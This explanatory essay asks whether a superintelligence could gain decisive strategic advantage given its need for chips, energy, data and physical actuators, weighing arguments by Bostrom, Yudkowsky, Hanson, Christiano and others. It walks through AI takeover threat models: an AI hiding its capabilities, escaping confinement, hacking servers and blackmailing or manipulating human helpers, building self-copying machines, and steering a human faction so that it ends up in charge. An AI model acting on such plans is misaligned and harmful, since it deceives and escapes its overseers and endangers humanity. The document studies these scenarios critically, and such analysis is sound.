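# Whether superintelligence alone could bring decisive strategic advantage, given its need for computing, storage, energy and physical resources

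## What decisive strategic advantage means and which resources it takes

Decisive strategic advantage means a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the whole world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might follow once machines surpass people in general intelligence. The idea behind it is older. Bostrom quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intellect far behind.

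Good's argument is about intelligence, but ruling the world takes more than that. An AI runs on chips that somebody has to manufacture and power. It needs measurements to learn new facts about the physical world and some physical means of acting on it, and it would face states with armies. Writers on AI disagree about whether enough intelligence could overcome these obstacles, and how quickly. They disagree partly because they use the same words for different things.

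### Ruling and destroying

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" the best human thinking in almost every field that matters. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, calls this definition fuzzy, and it leaves open how much counts as "greatly". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a weekly reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a stricter definition for decisive strategic advantage: technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

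An agent that fully used a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart it. Such a machine might disturb daily life so little that people would hardly notice it.

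The holder of an advantage might also decline to use it. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that for some years after the Second World War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower balked at how many people it would kill. It is also doubtful whether the bombs would have brought world domination. One member of Grace's reading group thought they could have. Another answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its factories, in 1941 and 1942.

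Pimpale proposes that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues developing its own. This is easier to check than "complete world domination", but it makes the size of an advantage depend on the scruples of whoever holds it. Bostrom separates ability from willingness, and argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a singleton. The advantage also depends on the period, since a technology that could dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*.

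Causing mass destruction is easier than ruling the world. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) gives the example of a person authorized to launch a nuclear power's arsenal, who could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. That person could cause hundreds of millions of deaths but could not make the survivors obey or stop the other side from firing back, and might well die in the exchange. Sotala introduced a second term, major strategic advantage, for an AI with this sort of power. It means a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where catastrophic means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths.

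The lower threshold matters because an AI might have reasons to act before it could achieve domination. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each achieve domination with enough preparation. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first, so either might act early despite a low chance of success. Even if a shortage of chips or factories would prevent domination, it might not prevent disaster.

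### Takeoff speed

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom distinguishes three speeds, according to *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's notes on his fourth chapter. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. Other writers use the labels differently. Pimpale, for example, expects today's language models to take months to years to become strongly superintelligent and calls that "slow", though it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

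To reason about speed Bostrom used a simple identity:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimization power (O) is the effort that human researchers or the system itself put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance (R) is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom rated the recalcitrance of human organizations as high, because people put vast effort into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. He thought hardware might have low recalcitrance, because a project with money can buy more of it.

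The identity is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until somebody says how O and R change as the system improves. Benthall works through two cases. Let the optimization power be αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution, growing with its intelligence I, and β is the steady contribution of outsiders. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β)/k

and intelligence grows exponentially. Now let recalcitrance rise in step with intelligence as well, because the system has picked the easy improvements and has to search longer for each new one. The top and bottom of the fraction then grow together, their ratio settles toward a constant, and intelligence climbs in something close to a straight line. The machine is still improving itself in the second case, but there is no explosion.

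Benthall is unfair to claim that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance. Grace's notes record several places where Bostrom expects diminishing returns. In one of his worked examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to another critic, quotes his caveat that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". He offered the equations as illustrations. Benthall does establish that self-improvement alone doesn't determine how fast intelligence would grow.

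Much then depends on when the system's own work becomes the main source of its progress, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. In Benthall's notation, it is where αI overtakes β. Grace gives an example of how far away the crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search product 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next one arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real but negligible. It would be much stronger for a system that did most of the research. Grace accepted that effort would rise once AI reached human level, but found the case for a fast takeoff weak on this point because Bostrom gave no numbers for how much effort would grow or how near the crossover was.

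### Why a faster takeoff widens the lead

A project gets a decisive advantage if its lead over the next project is big enough. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years. The value of such a lead depends on how much happens during it.

If, for illustration, capability could be measured in units and doubled at a steady rate, the advantage over a follower six months behind on the same growth curve would depend on the doubling time. With a doubling time of five years, the leader would be 7% ahead, which nobody would call decisive. With a doubling time of one month, it would be 64 times as capable as the follower, and with one week, about 67 million times. If the takeoff takes days, the leader finishes before the follower begins. Even if the follower starts before the leader finishes, an accelerating takeoff can leave it far less capable when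 the leader reaches superintelligence.

Followers can try to close a gap by, for example, hiring away the leader's staff or stealing its secrets. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from the research group Forethought, observes that leaks and spying happen at an ordinary human pace, so they wouldn't keep up if the leader started making progress a hundred times faster than normal. One of Grace's readers raises the opposite worry, that a rival with good enough spies could take the leader's code and run it the same day. That works only if the rival already has suitable computers.

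A slower takeoff makes a runaway leader less likely, since several projects can go through it at the same time, but it may not rule one out. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued from historical analogies that a gradual takeoff could still produce a winner, though Kokotajlo later added a note that the original argument "made a big mistake". Better arguments for the same conclusion are now based on economic growth.

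### One capable AI, many owners

Grace distinguishes between a very capable AI existing and an AI being in a position to take over. All the copies of an AI together might be far more capable than the rest of humanity's joint efforts, yet nobody would hold a decisive advantage if different parties controlled different copies and used them for different ends. She points out that this is the usual outcome for a new technology. A company that builds a powerful AI might sell versions of it to a range of organizations, with each version modified to serve its buyer. She compares this to the case of a lone inventor of writing, who might have thought the invention could let them seize power alone, but would probably have been wrong to hoard it.

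Whoever pays for an AI's servers may not be in charge. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, so no employee dares go against it. Bostrom's notion of an agency can also include many separate individuals who share the same values. Copies with a thousand different owners could therefore count as one strategic unit if they pursued a common goal and could coordinate. We can't tell from the number of copies the world can run whether they would act together.

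### The resources in dispute

Four units come up whenever people try to put numbers on this.

- A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one sum or multiplication of the kind a pocket calculator does. A person doing one every second would need about 32 million years to match one second of a chip rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, an ordinary figure for data-center AI chips of the mid-2020s.
- A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. A 300-page novel comes to roughly 120,000 tokens.
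- A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in which a trained model stores what it has learned, something like a single dial on a sound engineer's mixing desk. The largest models have a trillion or more.
- A watt measures how fast a device uses energy. A top AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a toaster.

The disputed resources are compute, storage, electricity, experimental data, actuators and time. Compute, meaning calculation, limits how many copies of an AI can run and how fast. Storage holds the AI's parameters and whatever it needs to remember, and electricity powers the chips.

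Experimental data is harder to buy. Benthall lists four ways a machine could get better at prediction: calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions, or gather better data. Calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and hardware limits their speed. A machine also can't improve its starting assumptions without evidence. Further improvement therefore requires new hardware or new data, both of which have to come from outside the machine. Benthall concludes that the danger of an intelligence explosion is negligible, but his argument doesn't support this, because the limits could still be very high.

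*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) separates intelligence from knowledge and control. Luuk defines intelligence as skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right. A system's knowledge starts as whatever it can read with the access it was given, and it has to get anything more by taking measurements or gaining unauthorized access. Control is the set of actions the system can actually carry out, including through actuators such as robots, factories, laboratories and people who follow instructions. Luuk argues that without some way to act or communicate, even perfect intelligence and knowledge have negligible effect on the world.

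How much of each resource an AI needs depends on its route to power. Pimpale notes that a cyberweapon takes only a computer, whereas a biological weapon takes a laboratory and a nuclear one takes enriched uranium or plutonium. All of these also take time, since chips have to be made and experiments have to be run, and meanwhile rivals and governments can notice what is going on.

There are therefore two questions, which people often argue about as if they were one. Could a superintelligence gain these resources at all? And could it gain them before others reacted? Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second. Four positions cover most of the debate:

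- Superior intelligence would be enough, because a mind far above the human level would find, earn or steal whatever else it lacked, as in the covert takeover that Bostrom sketches.
- A small project cannot outweigh the rest of the world, which is also innovating, a view that the economist Robin Hanson holds and that Paul Christiano shares in his reply to Bostrom.
- Experiments set the pace, because, as Luuk argues, a physical test takes just as long however clever the mind that chose it.
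- An AI lead becomes dominance through industrial growth, a route that Sytsma models in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, and that Forethought thinks could take the leading country past 99% of global output, provided it tried hard to get there.

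## The case that superior intelligence would be enough

People who think superior intelligence would be enough accept that an AI needs chips, money and people to do physical work. They think getting these is a problem like any other, and that an intelligent enough AI would solve it. The argument took sixty years to reach its present form.

### How the argument developed

The case began with Good's idea of machines that design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one in the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vernor Vinge repeats in his essay *Technological Singularity*. Good did not say how long each better machine would take to manufacture.

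Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the argument from intelligence to power in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006). He wrote that people who hear the word "intelligence" picture a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of 120, and conclude that brains are no match for money. He answered that the billionaire's social skills also come from the brain, and that no chimpanzee runs a company. He added that guns and money are also products of intelligence. Early humans had no great advantage in claws, teeth or armor, and an observer would have had no reason to expect that they would one day drive tanks.

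Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, then asked how much an AI would get back when it used its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The important number there was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky described what AI might look like in each case:

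- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain costs exponentially more work. Suppose the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work. A million units of work then buy 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 raises the total only to 6.000003.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing exponentially, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress.
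- **Explosion (k well above 1).** The first AI to get sustained returns pulls far ahead, because it can give itself a larger and faster brain, which no human inventor could do.

Yudkowsky argues for the intelligence explosion hypothesis. His main evidence is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to improve.

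Yudkowsky says the reactor is only an illustration, but it also shows why physical resources matter so much for speed. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and took two minutes to double its output, because its growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. In Yudkowsky's explosive case, the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing servers, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. If it had to wait, the same return on each round of investment would give a far slower takeoff.

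Bostrom's sixth chapter divides intelligence into six "superpowers": improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's notes on the chapter, explains that a skill is a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI with a hacking superpower would therefore outmatch all the world's other hackers and security experts together, and could be expected to seize many computers. The difficult part is getting from a very clever system to one with a superpower. Bostrom's answer is that one superpower can lead to the others. An AI that excelled at AI research could give itself social skills, for example, and one that excelled at strategy could maneuver people into improving it.

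Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, estimates how fast a machine could think. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. If a chip needed a thousand successive switching steps to do the work of one neural spike, it could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person and do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. Such a mind would also never sleep, and its copies could exchange what they had learned. The estimate covers the speed of one mind on 2025 hardware, but not how many chips that mind would need.

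Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Physics allows minds far more capable than ours.
2. A machine could think faster than a person, copy itself and also think better, and these advantages add up.
3. Such a mind could get money, access to computers and people to help it.
4. With those it could get matter and energy, in the form of laboratories, machines and power, on whatever scale it needed.
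5. Its opponents could not foresee its route well enough to block it.

It would follow that a superintelligence could take over the world if it wanted to. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, puts nearly all of this into a single premise, that a superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on Earth. Keeping the steps separate is better, because someone can easily accept the cognitive part and doubt the physical one.

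It is also uncertain whether AI can become superintelligent. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who thought exponentially growing complexity might one day stall AI research. This could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. Computers might then end up about as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge. Bengio offered this as an informed guess, and he has since become one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI.

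### Bostrom's takeover scenario

Bostrom describes a four-stage takeover by a superintelligence that has no equals yet and for some reason wants to control the world. At each stage, he assumes that some physical resource is available.

In the first stage, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, though people do most of the work at first. The project supplies the computers and electricity. Bostrom thought in 2014 that AI research required only a personal computer, which would make it hard for governments to monitor. Developers now train the leading models in large data centers, so a seed AI would probably start with far more computing power than he had in mind, but the data center's owner could turn off the power.

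The second stage begins when the AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. It then improves itself repeatedly until it is strongly superintelligent. This requires compute, and Bostrom seems to assume that the project's own machines are enough, since in his account the AI spreads to other people's computers only afterwards. If they aren't enough, the AI has to start acquiring hardware while it is still weak enough to get caught.

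The third stage is covert preparation. The AI makes a plan, hides how capable it has become, and talks or hacks its way out of any confinement. It then gets the extra servers, money, laboratories and people it needs from the existing economy. It can do this by breaking into computers, earning or stealing funds online, taking control of robots and automated laboratories, and persuading or hiring people to do the rest. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," Bostrom writes. He thinks one compliant human accomplice would probably be enough to complete this stage.

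An AI could plausibly get people to help it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, mentions language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. But getting people to attend an event is much easier than getting them to build a power station. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. If they're right, a clever AI could do more with existing robots.

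An AI could not always rely on money, because money only works while other people accept it. One member of Grace's reading group worried about a trading AI that would gather trillions of dollars. Another replied that people would sooner shut the stock markets, and go back to signing paper on a trading floor, than let one trader become so dominant. An AI could avoid this reaction by staying small or trading under many names, but hiding would get harder as it needed to buy more.

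In the last stage the AI no longer needs secrecy. It might first wipe out humanity with a weapon it has prepared in advance, and then cover the planet with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities, perhaps within days or weeks. In Bostrom's scenario, machines that copy themselves supply the enormous amount of matter and energy this takes, which no accomplice could provide.

The best-known account of how an AI could get such machines is Yudkowsky's, which Bostrom retells. The AI first solves the problem of how proteins fold, which lets it design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and pays, blackmails or fools somebody into mixing the vials. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker. This machine builds a better one, and so on, until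 the AI can make almost anything atom by atom. Yudkowsky imagined that all this might take a week, which for a mind running a million times faster than ours would be about 19,000 years of thinking. At the 10,000-fold speed in his book with Soares, it would be about 190 years, though the deliveries would take the same time at either speed.

AI has already done much of the first step. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, but no one has since built a molecular factory. This suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle, and that the later steps may depend on experiments as well as thought, though it doesn't prove that a superintelligence would fail at them.

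The scenario needs only one helper and a few vials because the replicators copy themselves. A replicator that weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, has to double 60 times to reach a tonne. That takes 20 hours if it doubles every 20 minutes, as some bacteria can in good conditions, and five years if it doubles once a month. Either way, it needs a tonne of suitable material and the energy to process it. Without a fast replicator, the AI would have to rely on what people have already built. Bostrom mentions hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets and hacking weapons, though he thinks these might be slower.

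He treats a scenario that people come up with as a lower bound on how quickly a superintelligence could succeed, since it could think of a better plan than any of ours. His case therefore doesn't rest on the scenario's details. But the scenario sets a bound only if it would work, and it wouldn't if the molecular machine can't be made from mail-order proteins.

Yudkowsky similarly argues that you can predict an outcome without foreseeing the route to it. If a friend who knows the city drives you to the airport, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict where you will end up. That prediction depends on knowing that the friend has a car and that a road goes there. Even a perfect chess player can't win with only a king. Intelligence can make up for some shortage of resources, but it is unclear how much.

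### Humans and other apes

The main evidence that intelligence brings power is our own species. Bostrom points out that human brains have only slightly more faculties than other animals' brains, yet humans have spaceflight and hydrogen bombs. Yudkowsky notes that chimpanzees are only "a hairbreadth away from us" in evolutionary terms, yet we have all the technology. If a small difference in intelligence led to such a large difference in power, a much larger one should matter even more.

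In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, without bringing a comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence's relation to us to be like ours to a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

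The elephant is not a very good comparison. Elephants have bigger brains than ours but don't invent things, while a superintelligence would by definition be better than us at planning and invention, the abilities that made us powerful. But Davis is right that power hasn't risen steadily with brainpower. It seems to have jumped once, when our ancestors passed some threshold, and we can't tell from a single jump how much more power greater intelligence would bring.

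One member of the reading group doubted that general intelligence explained humanity's rise. Bostrom himself writes that our intelligence lets us pass on culture more efficiently, so knowledge accumulates over generations. Perhaps the decisive change was specifically in how well we store and communicate information. Another member added that people 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet, and that changes in intelligence can't account for the rise since then. A third answered that Stone Age humans had already spread over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both points seem right, since individual intelligence was enough for humans to reach every habitable continent, but getting to the Moon took accumulated knowledge.

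The usual reply is that AI would also be better at accumulating knowledge. A copy of an AI starts with everything the original knew, whereas a child takes years to learn what its parents know. Adding hardware also improves an AI's storage and communication, but people can't be upgraded this way.

This is a good reply, but it weakens the comparison with apes. Humans had a growing stock of knowledge that chimpanzees almost entirely lacked. An AI would learn most of what it knows from its opponents' own books and papers, so at first its lead would consist only of what it could add. Thinking faster would help it add more. If the last 20,000 years of human progress had been only thinking, a mind 10,000 times as fast could have done it in two years. But much of that time went into growing crops, building furnaces and finding out which ideas worked, which faster thinking would have shortened much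 less.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Spanish conquest of the Americas, where both sides had the same kind of brain. They argue that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others. In 2014, a member of Grace's reading group gave the same example of decisive strategic advantage and said it was not a fluke because it had happened at least twice.

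*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, against an empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace, lost the capital in an uprising, and returned with allies to capture it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and also captured an emperor, though the Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572. Both men knew little about the places they were conquering. Cortés was also disobeying his superiors, and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him.

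Matthew Barnett, one of the critics Kokotajlo credits, thought disease was the real explanation. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and then his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro encountered, and within a few years it had killed between 60% and 90% of the population. Barnett pointed out that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Incas. Africans already had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

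Kokotajlo replied that the Spanish were vastly outnumbered even if disease killed 90% of the population. An empire 10,000 times the size of the invading force would still be 1,000 times its size after the epidemic. Barnett objected that a society that loses nine tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, its harvests and much of its will to fight. Kokotajlo then added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but later withdrew it after reading three long histories of the period.

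His best evidence against the disease explanation is a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque. By 1513 Afonso had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers, without help from plague or civil war and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons. But Afonso was only after ports and did not overthrow the great empires, so his case doesn't show that such a small force could conquer an empire without an epidemic.

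Cortés relied mostly on local allies in the final assault on the Aztec capital, where he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. A member of the reading group noted that many of these allies joined in the mistaken belief that they would keep a privileged position afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit allies in the same way. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which had an AI as its strategic adviser, and the war would somehow end with the AI in charge.

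This is a strong reply, and I think it is the most useful point drawn from the precedent because it directly addresses the shortage of physical resources. Cortés found people who already had weapons, food and a grievance against the Aztecs, so he didn't have to bring an army or feed one. An AI that did the same would not need a molecular factory to begin its takeover, but it would need a faction that was strong enough to win and didn't notice it was putting its adviser in power.

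The conquests are weaker evidence about intelligence itself, because the Spanish had no species-level advantage in intelligence over the Aztecs. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, and he attributes the difference to diplomatic and strategic cunning. But he thinks this cunning came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for more than a century. No AI would have experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, which is plausible, but the conquests aren't evidence that it would.

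### How long and how much

Bostrom argues that a capable enough mind could eventually get whatever resources it lacked. He describes a threshold of ability above which a patient and careful actor with no opponents could go on to take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks the threshold is low and that humanity is already above it. A mind at least as capable as humanity could therefore start with few resources and use them to get more, as humans did when they started with stone tools.

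That makes it hard to claim that a superintelligence could never become powerful enough to rule the world. But the argument depends on the AI being patient and having no opponents, and an AI seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have limited time and share the planet with others who could oppose it. In a review, Brundage found Bostrom's case for a rapid takeover provocative but thought it "hardly settles the issue".

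The premises contain very few quantities. "Far more capable" doesn't specify how many chips the AI would need, and "on whatever scale it needed" could mean anything from a beaker to power stations across a continent. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in population and resources. This version is easier to check because it depends on how many copies the world's computers could run, which can be estimated.

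Time matters just as much. Yudkowsky's route takes a week, Cortés needed about two years, and the Spanish needed forty to secure Peru. A superintelligence that needed forty years might still win, but by then other people would probably have built their own.

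## The case that a small project cannot outweigh the rest of the world

Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano argue that a small project would have to compete from the start with a world that has far more people, money and computers to invent things with.

### Christiano's calculation

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2014 as a guest of Grace's reading group that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. The group also usually gains by selling, because a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. In a war, selling might arm the enemy, but Christiano expected allies to share with each other until only a handful of factions remained.

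Anyone who thinks AI will give a small group a decisive strategic advantage has to explain why AI is unlike earlier technologies. Bostrom's main answer is that AI could suddenly make its owner much more productive. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

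If anything, the estimate is too low. World output in 2014 was about $80 trillion. A billion-dollar team that became 10,000 times as productive would match a $10 trillion economy, roughly the size of China's at the time. Christiano made the same point when another member challenged him. He said a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest share of output, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries, which then spent about $1.8 trillion a year. But 10,000-fold would be more than enough if the team only had to do more research than everyone else, since the world spent less than $2 trillion a year on research and development.

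The leading AI companies are now much bigger than the team he imagined. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. With world output at roughly $120 trillion and military spending at roughly $3 trillion, the gains needed come out as follows:

| To match | A $1 billion team in 2014 | A $50 billion company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 80,000-fold | 2,400-fold |
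| World military spending | 1,800-fold | 60-fold |

In 2014 the team would have had to double in size about 16 times to match the world economy. OpenAI would have to double about 11 times, and the AI industry as a whole fewer times than that. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes an OpenAI paper arguing that private spending on AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

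Size alone is therefore a weaker objection than it was. A 60-fold gain is enormous, but machines have raised output per worker by more than that in some trades, such as cotton spinning, though this took decades.

OpenAI would probably need more than a 60-fold improvement to match the world's armies. Revenue is a yearly flow, while armies own weapons and bases that took decades to build. OpenAI's revenue would also shrink if the company kept its best systems from customers. It does spend more than it earns, so the true multiple between its budget and military spending is somewhat lower. The biggest problem is that OpenAI's gain has to be relative to everyone else's. If AI also made the rest of the world ten times as productive, OpenAI would need a 24,000-fold gain to match world output. Its competitors sell similar systems, so much of any gain would probably be shared.

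Revenue can also make a project look weaker than it is. One member of the reading group imagined becoming 10,000 times better at building houses but building only his own, which would have no noticeable effect on the local economy. Similarly, an AI that put all its effort into improving itself could become far more capable without its revenue showing it, until it started doing something else.

### Hanson on why one project seldom pulls far ahead

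Hanson had made a related argument in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden, local intelligence explosion.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving each other, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

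The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

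Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his feedback loop was too weak. In his view, a competitor's success depends on how quickly it can use its output in its next round of work, and better office software does little to improve its users' brains. An AI that redesigned its own mind would have a much tighter loop. This seems right about Engelbart, but it leaves open whether only one project would have a tighter loop or everybody would.

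Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They shrink when firms buy inputs from each other, share standards or learn each other's secrets. Early life on Earth seems to have produced an extreme lead, since one form eliminated all trace of any other. Farming and industry produced much smaller leads, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added several of his own, but he and Hanson disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI.

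In Hanson's view, "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills. In his 2014 response to Bostrom's book, he compared expecting a lone superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith hearing that "industry" is coming and imagining that he will forge one himself and wave it about in the town square. Industry required thousands of inventions in thousands of places. If intelligence is similar, a project has to improve an enormous number of components, and there is no obvious reason it would do this faster than the rest of the world. Outsiders can also use the project's better software to write their own. The project can cut itself off to prevent this, but then it loses the income it needs to grow.

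Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016). He wrote that for a local intelligence explosion to happen, a small team and its AI must become better than the rest of the world put together at some combination of theft and innovation, while everyone else is working hard to innovate and to protect themselves from thieves. He thought this sounded like the plot of a comic book with a super-villain. His 15 reasons for doubt included that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

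Evidence since then has been mixed for this view. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson also thought that AI was probably at least a century away, partly because of evidence that innovation mostly consists of many small advances. That forecast now looks badly wrong. So does the idea that every skill needs its own painstaking improvement, because training one large model on more data has improved its programming, mathematics and writing together.

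Hanson did better at predicting where AIs' skills would come from. Yudkowsky had expected AIs to learn mostly for themselves from raw data, while Hanson said they would have to inherit large chunks of what humans already know. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, gave Hanson this point because current systems rely so heavily on imitating people. Nobody owns most of the human knowledge these systems learn from, and several companies have trained strong models on much the same public text, which is roughly what we would expect from Hanson's argument from diffusion.

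Yudkowsky's deepest objection was to adding up minds as if they were dollars. Ten thousand researchers working for a year can't do what a hundred researchers could do in a hundred years, he wrote, and four chimpanzees don't equal one human, though their combined brain volume is the same. If he is right, the table above compares the wrong quantities. A project with 0.04% of the world's income might have the only mind able to solve a problem, and no amount of spending on lesser minds would make up for that. Hanson replied that research laboratories do trade speed against salary and experience when they hire. That is true of human researchers, but they differ from each other much less than people differ from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger if one project has a mind of a different kind than if several projects have nearly the same mind.

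### Ways around the size of the economy

A project doesn't need more than half of world output to win. The reading group member who challenged Christiano pointed out that controlling a carefully chosen part would be enough, such as all the armies in the northern hemisphere. The military row of the table therefore matters more than the output row. A project that could disable armies without matching them would need even less.

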